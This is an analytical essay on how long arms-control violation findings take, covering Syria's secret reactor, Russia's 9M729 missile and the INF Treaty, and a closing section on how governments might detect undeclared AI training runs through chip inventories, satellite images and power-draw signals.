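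Excavators at al-Kibar uncovered the cooling system, which the agency confirmed was consistent with a reactor's. In its report of 1 September 2026, the agency confirmed the type of reactor, named a plant in Syria that had made its fuel, and concluded that the former government had failed to report the reactor or the plant.

The report is also relevant to the CIA's low rating. Hindustan Times' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* notes that the IAEA linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities", a step that American analysts could not find in 2007. A plan for reprocessing makes a weapons programme more likely, especially since the reactor was not configured to produce electricity. But press accounts of the report mention no work on a warhead. Grossi said the reactor was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but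 that nobody can judge intentions (Antena 3, *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*).

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted unanimously to end the 2011 finding, as AP's *UN nuclear watchdog's board ends probe into Syria's past secret nuclear program* reports, while asking Syria to continue the excavation. Roberts had found few cases in which a state returned to compliance without a change of regime, and Syria too returned only after its regime changed.

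### The argument over striking first

The case for the strike depends on timing. By early August 2007 Syria had finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house, and American officials thought the reactor could start at any moment, though weeks or months of testing were likely first. A reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. At 25 megawatts it would make about 8 kilograms in a year of continuous running, enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure.

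If Israel had not bombed the reactor, the reactor had started early in 2008, and the Board had still taken until June 2011 to make its finding, the used fuel could by then have contained enough plutonium for two or three bombs, even with regular stoppages. Syria would still have needed a reprocessing plant to extract it.

Israel had to strike before the reactor started running, which was earlier than Syria could have built its first bomb. Bombing a reactor that had been running could have scattered radioactive material beside the Euphrates. The Hudson Institute notes that almost everyone in Israel agreed the reactor had to be destroyed before it went into operation. A government that relies on force has to act before the target becomes too dangerous to hit, which may be long before breakout.

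A formal finding of violation would not by itself have stopped Syria's work on the reactor. North Korea kept its plutonium after the IAEA's Board found against it in 1993. Telling the IAEA before the strike would also have warned Syria, which might have defended the site or hurried to load the fuel. Brookings adds that, because of the strike, the world did not have to worry about Islamic radicals capturing a reactor during Syria's civil war, though nobody could have counted on that benefit in 2007. According to JTA, Bush later praised the strike, which he had refused to carry out.

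Going through the inspectors would probably have taken less than three years, however. The agency took that long to judge a building that Israel had bombed and Syria had buried. An intact reactor would have been easier to identify, and a refusal to open it would also have been evidence. If Syria had started the reactor, warm water would have flowed into the river. The American plan would have made the photographs public while the building was still standing, and backed them with the threat of an attack. No one knows whether Assad would have given in or stalled, as North Korea did, until the reactor was running.

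The strongest objection to striking first is that bombing a site destroys evidence of innocence as well as guilt. If the CIA had been wrong about al-Kibar, as it was about Iraq's aluminium tubes, Syria could not have shown inspectors an intact missile building. The agencies turned out to be right about the reactor, which reflects well on their analysis, but other governments cannot infer from this one case how often they would be right.

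Striking before a formal finding also weakens the IAEA, whose judgement other states are supposed to accept. Iran's delegation told the agency's Board in September 2026 that the attacker should be held to account (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna's *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026)). Iran has an obvious interest in that argument, but the agency itself made a milder version of it in 2011.

The bombing contributed less to the loss of evidence than critics of the strike suggest. Syria cleared the site in seven weeks, and the agency needed about two months to get inspectors there once it had the information. Inspectors would probably have arrived too late even if Washington had shared its information on the day of the strike. To arrive in time, they would have needed it before the bombing.

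The strike destroyed the reactor, but Syria's uranium fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years, through a civil war. Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a weapon, and without a reactor Syria could not turn it into plutonium, so the strike did remove the most important part of the programme.

The more inspectors know about a site, the more knowledge a strike can destroy. They knew nothing about al-Kibar when Israel bombed it, so the strike interrupted no monitoring. In Iran, the attacks of June 2025 ended inspectors' continuous knowledge of the enriched uranium, as Murphy explains in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026).

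## Russia's 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The United States accused Russia of building the 9M729 missile in breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eventually published photographs of the reactor in the Syrian case, but it has described its evidence against the 9M729 only in words. Its public finding came six years after the missile's first flight tests. Its NATO allies took another four years to endorse the finding, and by then Russian units already had the missile.

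### What the treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, and their launchers. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Each side could inspect listed sites in the other's territory until May 2001, several years before Russia began work on the 9M729.

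The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft, even if they flew just as far. It also let each side test them on land, as long as the launcher was fixed in place, used only for testing and distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a report for Congress last updated in August 2019, explains how the treaty measured range. It defined the range of a cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. A missile tested to only 400 kilometres was therefore still illegal if its tank held enough fuel for 2,000. If one missile of a type was illegal, all missiles of that type were.

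### Two tests that each looked legal

Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told reporters in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the programme. In his statement, published as ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, he dated the start of development to the mid-2000s or earlier. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which made it look like a legal short-range weapon. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Coats thought Russia had expected its tests of legal cruise missiles at the same site to provide cover.

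Neither kind of test was strong evidence of a violation on its own, because Russia was also developing legal naval missiles and legal short-range ground missiles. For an analyst who saw only one kind, the likelihood ratio would have been close to one. The case depended on showing that the same missile had flown in both, and Coats did not explain how the agencies had established that. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that this pattern partly explained why the Obama administration had never released "smoking gun" evidence.

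In July 2014 the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested instead that the agencies had argued for years about the missile, or that its early flights had stayed under 500 kilometres. According to Coats, the early flights were the long ones, and the Americans did not yet know that the missile was meant for a ground launcher.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
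| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests at Kapustin Yar, in the west of the country |
| End of 2011 | US officials get their first indications of a problem and brief Congress |
| May 2013 | Washington first complains privately to Moscow |
| January 2014 | Washington briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation |
| November 2016 | The treaty's joint commission meets and makes no progress |
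| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | A White House official publicly names the missile as the 9M729 |
| October 2018 | President Donald Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
| 4 December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers jointly declare that the missile violates the treaty |
| 23 January 2019 | Russia puts the missile's canister on display |
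| 2 February 2019 | Washington gives six months' notice, and both countries suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The US withdrawal takes effect |

### Was the charge held back?

In 2010 the Obama administration was asking the Senate to approve New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Critics in Congress suspected that the administration had kept quiet about the missile to protect the treaty. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, raised the question in February 2014. At a hearing in December 2015, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *One Year Later* (2016), Representative Mike Turner said the administration had known of the violation in 2008 and waited until 2014 to announce it.

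Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the hearing that American agencies saw the tests begin in 2008 but had no reason to think them illegal, because Russia could have been developing a naval or air-launched missile. She said the first signs of a problem came at the end of 2011. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, added in writing that the agencies had known of no Russian activity inconsistent with the INF Treaty when the United States ratified New START. Gottemoeller also counted about 60 briefings, hearings and meetings with Congress on the subject.

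Mike Rogers, who chaired the armed services subcommittee on strategic forces, had begun the questioning by reading out a recent Denver Post interview that quoted her as saying Russia had tested a ground-launched missile "starting in 2008". She answered that the newspaper had got this wrong.

Coats's later account makes her explanation more credible. He served under Trump, who had no reason to protect Obama's record, and he confirmed that the early long-range tests used a fixed launcher. But he did not say when Russia first used a mobile one. If American agencies saw such a launch before December 2010 and recognised the missile, the critics were right, but the public record does not show whether they did.

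Gottemoeller's answer also does not explain why nearly a year and a half passed between the first indications and the complaint to Moscow, or why another 14 months passed before the public finding. The Congressional Research Service thought the agencies probably needed data from many launches to be confident. That fits the State Department's statements. On 30 January 2014, its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, still referred only to the "possibility" of a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her as saying that an interagency review was still going on.

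Starting privately also made diplomatic sense, because Russia could have ended the missile programme without admitting anything, though it did not do so. The Soviet Union had no such option with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which it could not have removed unnoticed.

### Evidence that Washington would not show

The State Department's reports for 2014, 2015 and 2016 accused Russia without naming the missile or citing evidence. Shortly before the 2014 report, Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* noted that open sources held little hard information about the missile then under suspicion, the R-500, which turned out to be the wrong one. Other outside experts suspected the RS-26 ballistic missile, or thought that Russia had merely fired a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. As late as February 2017, The Moscow Times (2017) described the American claims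 as vague.

Washington had reason to be careful about disclosing its evidence. According to Coats, Russia answered every complaint by denying it and demanding more information, to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Representative William Keating had described the same danger at the 2015 hearing. India had used knowledge of American intelligence methods to hide its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests.

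Secrecy therefore slowed everyone who had to take the word of American analysts, but not the analysts themselves, who could see the evidence. It also let Moscow claim for years that it did not know which missile Washington meant.

That claim was hard to believe by 2017. The State Department reported that year that it had given Russia the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. Russia therefore already had these details when they were kept from the public, though publishing them might have helped other countries work out what American sensors can see.

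Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed only after a US official named it publicly, four and a half years after the first private complaint. Christopher Ford of the National Security Council did so in a speech on 29 November 2017, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports. The name alone revealed little about how the Americans knew the missile's range, so releasing it earlier would probably have saved time. But it would not have ended the dispute, because Russia immediately began to argue about the range instead.

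### Convincing the allies

The missile threatened Europe more than the United States, so a finding that European governments rejected would have been of limited use. But the public record does not show how much of the underlying intelligence they saw. A government that hears another government's conclusion without seeing the evidence can judge it only by how often such conclusions are right.

Suppose an ally puts the chance of a violation at 25 per cent. It thinks American agencies would accuse Russia 90 per cent of the time if Russia were cheating and, remembering Iraq, 20 per cent of the time if it were not. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the ally's estimate to 60 per cent. If the secret evidence has a ratio of 50, an ally who could examine it would reach 94 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why repeating the finding in 2015, 2016,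 2017 and 2018 could add little. Each report came from the same accuser and, as far as outsiders could tell, relied on the same evidence.

The allies also had a political reason to wait. Gottemoeller told Congress in 2015 that the allies were very keen to keep the treaty in force. A joint declaration that Russia had broken it would have strengthened the Americans who wanted to leave the treaty.

Trump removed that reason when he announced the withdrawal in October 2018, before the allies had endorsed the finding. In the last week of November, Coats travelled to Brussels to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers declared that the allies had concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and they supported the American finding of a "material breach". Reagan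 had never declared a material breach over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Breaking Defense reported that all 29 NATO members agreed to the 2018 declaration.

The declaration was also part of a bargain. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* reports that allies led by Germany pressed US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance. He gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in return the ministers declared the breach. New information from Coats may have helped, but the allies had known of the charge for almost five years. The timing suggests that politics accounted for much of the delay, since they endorsed the finding when refusing could no longer keep the United States in the treaty and agreeing gained two more months.

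### Russia's defence

After acknowledging the 9M729, Russia described it as an improved missile for the Iskander-M, a short-range system it had already deployed. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

This was weak evidence, because a cruise missile that can fly much farther can also fly 480 kilometres. The American charge was about the earlier flights from a fixed launcher, and Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about them. The refusal was more telling than the test, because if those flights had involved a legal naval missile, Russia could have said which one. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that Russian officials had offered this explanation in their talks with the Americans.

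According to press reports, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered on 15 January 2019 to show the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to prove that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, Gottemoeller's successor as under secretary of state, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly.

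Eight days later Russia went ahead with a display of the missile's canister for foreign military attachés and the press. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the legal 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. NATO countries sent no officials, and the Americans pointed out that observers could not tell the missile's range from a canister on a stand.

They were right about the canister. Thompson's broader argument was less convincing, because a missile's range depends largely on its fuel and weight, so inspectors who could measure both would have learned something about the range. They would still have needed to know that the missile Russia showed them was the one it had deployed.

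Russia made three charges of its own. Two were that the United States broke the treaty by using intermediate-range rockets as targets in missile-defence tests and by arming drones that could fly more than 500 kilometres. The United States replied that the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages in research, and that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return to base.

The third charge, about the launchers in Romania, was more serious because the US Navy uses a version of the same launcher, the Mk-41, to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. American officials answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment, and that nobody had tested it with a ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service thought the treaty's definitions supported Washington, but Moscow would be hard to convince because the treaty did not require any visible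 difference between the two versions. Russia could not check the software by looking at the launcher, just as Europeans could not tell a missile's range by looking at its canister.

### Too late to change Moscow's mind

The public finding came about two and a half years before Russia deployed the missile, so the United States had detected the violation in time to respond, but it had not settled on a response that would stop Russia. At the December 2015 hearing, McKeon said the Pentagon was making its response part of wider plans to defend Europe. Gottemoeller said the administration had considered economic sanctions over the missile but had not imposed any. She also said she saw no point in calling the treaty's joint commission until Russia showed some willingness to acknowledge the missile. The commission eventually met weeks before Russia deployed it.

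The Trump administration announced economic measures against the missile's makers in December 2017 and began research, within the treaty's limits, on an American equivalent. By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the 9M729.

The violation did more political than military damage. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told senators in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage, and McKeon had pointed out that Russia already had sea- and air-launched missiles of similar range. But Trump also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build missiles that the treaty banned for the United States. After the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, the United States and Russia were free to build them too.

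## Where the time went, and who wanted a quick or a slow answer

The table gives the main dates in each case. A question mark means the date is inferred from the public record or disputed. The table leaves out India's 1998 tests because India broke no treaty.

| Case | Activity began | First anomaly | Confident in private | Official finding | Proof or admission | Anomaly to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
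| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979–80 | July 1983 | January 1984? | February 1985 | Admission, October 1989 | 1 year 7 months |
| Yellow rain | Never shown | Summer 1975? | August 1981? | September 1981 | None; bees explained the spots | 6 years? |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | April 1979 (leak) | Early 1980? | Unclear | January 1984? | Admission, May 1992 | 4 years? |
| Vela flash | September 1979? | September 1979 | October 1979, then disputed | None | None | – |
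| Lop Nor event | June 2020? | June 2020? | Not public | February 2026 | None | Up to 5 years 7 months |
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | Early 1980s | Missed until 1991 | 1991 | None before the 1991 war | Equipment photographed, June 1991 | – |
| Iraq's supposed nuclear revival | No programme | March 2001 | By September 2002 | October 2002 | Disproved by 2004 | 1 year 7 months |
| North Korea's plutonium | By 1989? | July 1992 | Late 1992? | April 1993 | None for the missing plutonium | 9 months |
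| Iran, first case | Mid-1980s? | August 2002? | November 2003? | September 2005 | Breaches documented, November 2003 | 3 years? |
| Iran, second case | By the early 2000s | Early 2019 | Unclear | June 2025 | None | Over 6 years |
| Syria's reactor | 2001? | 2001 | Spring 2007 | June 2011 | Confirmed, September 2026 | 10 years |
| Russia's 9M729 | Mid-2000s? | End of 2011 | By May 2013? | July 2014 (NATO: December 2018) | No admission of a violation | 2 years 7 months |

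The median interval is about three and a half years for the ten cases that have one in the last column. Some intervals depend heavily on where the count starts. Tucker traces the refugees' reports of poison attacks back to the summer of 1975, but the first known embassy telegram dates from September 1978, so the yellow rain finding took six years counting from the first date or three from the second.

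Iran's first case could also be dated from earlier, in January 1993. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report*, recalls that American officials wrote in that month's compliance report that Iran was in the early stages of a nuclear weapons programme. Counting from then, the Board took more than twelve years to reach its finding. Christopher Ford had helped run the State Department's verification bureau under President George W. Bush, and he later publicly named the 9M729.

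### The slowest stage

In several cases most of the time passed before anyone noticed a problem. Iraq's enrichment work went undetected for about ten years, and Iran's undeclared activities were at least 15 years old when inspectors took samples at Turquzabad. The Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for three or four years, about twice as long as the United States then took to reach a finding. The 9M729 had been flying for three years before American agencies suspected a violation.

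Syria is the clearest case of slow analysis, since American agencies took six years to work out what the North Koreans were helping to build. Analysts argued about Iraq's aluminium tubes for a year and a half without making the comparison that would have helped most. After the Vela flash, intelligence analysts were confident within weeks, but the White House panel then reopened the question of what the satellite had detected, which is still unresolved.

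Political confirmation was the slowest stage in Iran's first case, where the Board waited 22 months to confirm breaches that inspectors had already documented. It was also slow in the case of the 9M729, where NATO took more than four years to endorse the American finding. In the North Korean case, it took only the last 51 days of the nine months.

Admissions took even longer. Moscow admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation nearly five years after the American finding. Yeltsin blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk outbreak eight years after Washington formally accused Moscow of keeping a biological weapons programme. Both admissions came from leaders who had inherited the violation, as did Syria's 2026 disclosure of its hidden uranium.

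### What shortened a case

Physical evidence helped most when somebody could check it against other evidence, as with North Korea's plutonium and waste or the photographs from inside the Syrian building. The Minnesota laboratory's toxin results failed that kind of check. Defectors' claims also need checking. Hussein Kamil's defection helped force Iraq to admit how much biological agent it had made, while Curveball's stories misled the CIA for years because nobody had tested them.

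Early access saved inspectors time. Within about two months of returning to Iraq, the IAEA had tentatively reached the right conclusion about the tubes. Meselson's team traced the anthrax to its source in only two visits to Sverdlovsk, but it had to wait 13 years for the first.

A fixed deadline works only when a stage is waiting for a decision, as it did when the Board gave North Korea a month. But the three-week deadline for the 2002 estimate on Iraq did not settle the argument about the tubes.

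The official accusation that came soonest after the evidence behind it was almost certainly wrong. Haig announced, 27 days after Watson reported the laboratory result, that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare. The estimate on Iraq, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks, was also wrong. Two cases cannot show that speed causes error, but in both, officials went ahead without an obvious check. In the first it was a second laboratory's test of the toxins, and in the second it was the specifications of the Italian rocket.

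### Reasons to accuse early

A government may hurry a finding because it wants to use force, leave a treaty or escape a restriction. The Bush administration was already preparing its public case against Iraq when senators asked for the estimate. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test while it was seeking a broader nuclear agreement that would include Beijing. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) cites a former senior official who said the government had declassified information about the 2020 event, so someone had decided to release it then.

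An accuser's motive affects how much outsiders should learn from an accusation, though it does not make the accusation false. In an invented example, a government with nothing to gain accuses 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of innocent states. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises a 10 per cent suspicion to 64 per cent. If a government looking for a pretext accuses 95 per cent of cheats and half of the innocent, the ratio is 1.9 and the suspicion rises only to 17 per cent. This reasoning helps to explain why the 2014 finding on the 9M729 deserved more trust than many Europeans gave it. The Obama administration wanted to keep the INF Treaty, so a false accusation would have damaged its own policy.

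In April 2019 the State Department's annual compliance report caused a dispute inside the government. Landay and Mohammed (2019), in *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report*, write that the public version was 12 pages long, down from 45 the year before, and mostly about Iran. It left out the judgement of American agencies and the IAEA that Iran had ended its weapons programme in 2003. The department posted the document, removed it and restored it a day later. A congressional aide feared its purpose was to "help build a case for military intervention", while a spokeswoman said the department had carefully assessed all the relevant information.

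That August the department issued what CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* calls a completely revised version, closer in tone to earlier editions. Critics on the other side then complained. According to Rosen's *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (2019), an earlier draft had described intercepted evidence of Iranian attempts to buy items for nuclear weapons work, but the published text mentioned only "concerns". Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which version was closer to the intelligence.

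### Reasons to keep quiet

Governments also have reasons not to find a violation. In *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, Ford (2011) repeats an example from David Kay, a former chief weapons inspector in Iraq. After the First World War, Allied inspectors ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles because their governments were not prepared to act on them.

Automatic penalties can have the same effect. President Clinton said in 1998 that a law imposing automatic sanctions "puts enormous pressure on whoever is in the executive branch to fudge" the facts. Despite many reports in the 1990s that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan, the State Department kept insisting that the evidence was not strong enough for sanctions. The US government eventually admitted the transfers had happened, and Clinton waived the penalty. In the Vela case, the American aid law gave Carter a similar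 reason to prefer an uncertain finding.

Negotiators may also want to leave a question open. In 1994 the Clinton administration believed that North Korea probably already had one or two nuclear weapons, and it set that question aside so that it could stop the country from making many more. Ford thinks the Bush administration tried something similar after American analysts concluded in 2002 that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. By 2007 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, was referring only to "certain purchases of equipment". In 2008 he agreed to a confidential side letter in which Washington would state its beliefs about the programme and North Korea would merely "acknowledge" them.

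Ford was a party to this argument, since his bureau wanted strict verification and had lost a struggle in 2003–04 over who would draft the American proposals. There was also a legitimate reason for caution. Some of the evidence concerned aluminium tubes, and the agencies had just been badly wrong about Iraq's tubes. Ford argues that the doubts about North Korea proved unfounded.

A government may keep a finding entirely secret to protect its sources. According to Ford (2010), the government classified more than one of its non-compliance findings in full because even mentioning the subject would have exposed how it knew. Publicity can also endanger allies, which American officials feared when they kept quiet about Syria's reactor for seven months.

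Ratification was another motive, and it influenced judgements about nuclear testing in both directions. The Obama administration wanted the Senate to approve the test ban treaty. Its 2010 compliance report had a single paragraph on testing, which said there were "no indications" that any of the five recognised nuclear powers had broken its promise not to test, but acknowledged that nobody had publicly defined what the promises covered. A year earlier, members of a congressional commission who opposed the treaty had written that Russia was apparently testing at low yields and China possibly was. Ford, a critic of the treaty, called the paragraph an attempt to reassure. His criticism was fair, because looking for signs of a breach requires knowing what would count as one.

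An accused government usually gains from delay, whatever the final verdict. North Korea emptied its reactor, Syria buried its ruins and Russia deployed its missile while others were still collecting evidence or discussing what to do. Delay can also last until the power to impose a penalty expires. The Europeans began restoring UN sanctions on Iran only 51 days before they would have lost the power to do so. An innocent government normally has more reason to hurry, because proof of innocence would end a damaging suspicion, although Saddam Hussein also stalled.

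### Drafting the American verdict

The annual compliance report has its own delays, because the State Department's verification bureau drafts it and then the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies have to clear it. Crail's *Compliance Report Delays Continue* reports that the edition covering 2001 came out in June 2003 and the one covering 2002 and 2003 in August 2005. The next appeared in July 2010.

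The bureau caused some of the delay itself. It began using more highly classified intelligence and giving each country's full history, then had to negotiate what it could write in public, secret and top-secret versions. A former official told Crail that some people in government were using the missing report to weaken the bureau. Ford adds that after the invasion of Iraq every office understood that a finding might help to start a war, so they all fought over the wording.

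Drafters can also choose a category that commits the government to less. CSIS explains that the 2020 summary distinguished between findings that a state had broken a legal obligation, lapses in political commitments, and "concerns" on which the government could not decide. Most of the material on Chinese testing was listed under concerns. Liang quotes the 2019 edition's judgement that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". A case can remain a concern for years while its evidence barely changes.

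The law requires the report to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, as far as is practicable in unclassified form (U.S. Code, *sec. 2593a*). The case of Russia's 9M729 missile shows how much that qualification allows. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) notes that every public edition from 2010 to 2013 said no issues had been raised under the INF Treaty. After the 2013 edition came out that July, *No Evidence of INF Treaty Violation in 2013 Compliance Report* (Thielmann, 2013) saw no obvious basis in it for a House committee's charge that Russia was violating nuclear agreements. Washington had privately complained to Moscow two months earlier. The edition covered events only to the end of 2012, so its wording may have been accurate. But The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation's news site, later pointed out that the classified versions had already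 recorded concerns, so readers who treated the public silence as evidence of compliance were misled.

### How much proof is enough

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher offers a general explanation of why these arguments last so long. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she concluded that states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think that checking it will not cost too much. Opponents of a treaty stress the difficulties of checking it, which are usually real. Daley summarises her view as saying that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Instruments and error rates limit the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within it.

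Both sides of the debate over a nuclear test ban agreed that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal. Opponents assumed the best geology and the most skilful cheat, and treated any remaining chance of successful cheating as reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters assumed that a cheat would struggle to dig the cavity and contain the gas.

Some demands for verification were never meant to succeed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification* cites the American arms negotiator Gerard Smith, who wrote that President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would refuse. Washington may not have welcomed inspections either. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft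 maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

Political conditions also help determine what tools investigators have. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, scored arms control treaties on the strength of their verification. The INF Treaty got 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82, although biological weapons are hardly less dangerous than missiles. For outliers like the convention, politics at the time of negotiation explained the score better than the danger of the weapons did. Investigators of the Sverdlovsk outbreak had no right to visit the city, partly because of what governments had been willing to sign in 1972.

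Gallagher's argument applies to findings as well as treaties, since someone has to decide how much proof justifies an accusation. But it has limits, because better access can change minds. According to Van Der Vink and Paine's *The politics of verification* (1993), the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to check two nuclear test treaties from 1982 to 1990. The talks changed attitudes to Soviet compliance, even though some participants misused technical arguments for political ends.

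### Disputes that never became famous

The table's cases were chosen because they became public disputes or dramatic surprises. By early 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of 14 violations, with varying certainty, and the table includes at most three of them. Many anomalies never led to a charge.

Some disputes ended quietly. Ford (2020) describes early problems in carrying out the INF Treaty that the Soviet Union fixed without admitting it had broken the rules. Other disputes were settled in the Standing Consultative Commission before Reagan took office, though Richard Perle objected that Carter's team had resolved its concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". If Perle was right, some of these quick settlements missed real violations.

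Libya is missing for a different reason. American officials raised concerns about its nuclear compliance in January 1993. Libya began secret talks with the CIA and British intelligence in March 2003 and publicly gave up its weapons programmes that December. This last stage took nine months and needed no vote, but by then the concern had been on record for almost eleven years.

Leaving out the anomalies that are settled quietly could greatly raise the average. Suppose 90 out of 100 anomalies end after three months of private talks, and the other ten become famous disputes that last four years each. The average is seven and a half months, but someone who studies only the famous disputes will report four years. Nobody has published the real proportions, because the records of private talks and abandoned suspicions are mostly secret.

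The table therefore shows how long a dispute lasts once it has become serious, but it is little help in estimating how likely an anomaly is to become one. The median also leaves out unfinished disputes such as the Vela flash, which has no interval in the last column because no finding ever came. Leaving them out makes disputes look shorter than they are.

The table has no rows for violations that nobody noticed. Iraq's enrichment programme might have gone unnoticed if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, and so might Syria's store of uranium fuel if Assad had not fallen.

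## What ambiguous evidence of AI training looks like

Suppose governments have agreed to ban undeclared training runs above a set amount of computation. To train an AI model, developers use thousands of chips to process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers that make up the model. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer users' questions. The agreement permits inference, declared training and training runs below the limit.

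The earlier cases are an imperfect guide to such an agreement, because many of them concerned forbidden objects. Analysts knew that a treaty forbade the Krasnoyarsk radar once they knew it was for early warning, and that another forbade Russia's 9M729 missile once they knew how far it could fly. AI chips would be legal, and they can serve customers one week and train a secret model the next, so a government that found a hidden hall full of them would still have to show what they had computed.

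It would also have to show how much computing was done. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed agreements with outright bans, which start at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations (individual calculations). Because chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing power, explains the unit in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It compares the number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations a chip can in theory perform each second with the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100 chip. At that speed, which real training runs do not reach, 1,000 H100-equivalents would need six days to perform 10^24 operations, two months for 10^25 and 16 years for 10^27.

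| Signal | What monitors observe | Innocent activity that looks the same | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips that left the factory but appear at no declared site | Smuggling for ordinary business, storage, clerical mistakes | Spot checks of chips, suppliers' records |
| Satellite images | Heavy cooling equipment at an undeclared building | Ordinary data centres, cryptocurrency mines, factories | Electricity records, a visit |
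| Power draw | A cycle that repeats about once a second | Permitted training, other repetitive computing, the chips' own power controls | A list of the site's normal cycles, records of its work |
| Network or on-chip records | Activity that does not match the declaration | Rounding differences, faulty devices, inefficient software | Repeating the declared work on trusted chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | An account of an undeclared run | Misunderstanding, partial knowledge, a grudge | Documents or physical details that inspectors can check |

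### Chips missing from the inventory

Monitors could learn fairly accurately how many AI chips exist, because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms produce the fast memory they need. Finding out who has the chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace much of this remainder, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

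Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. The buildings Epoch had identified housed only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

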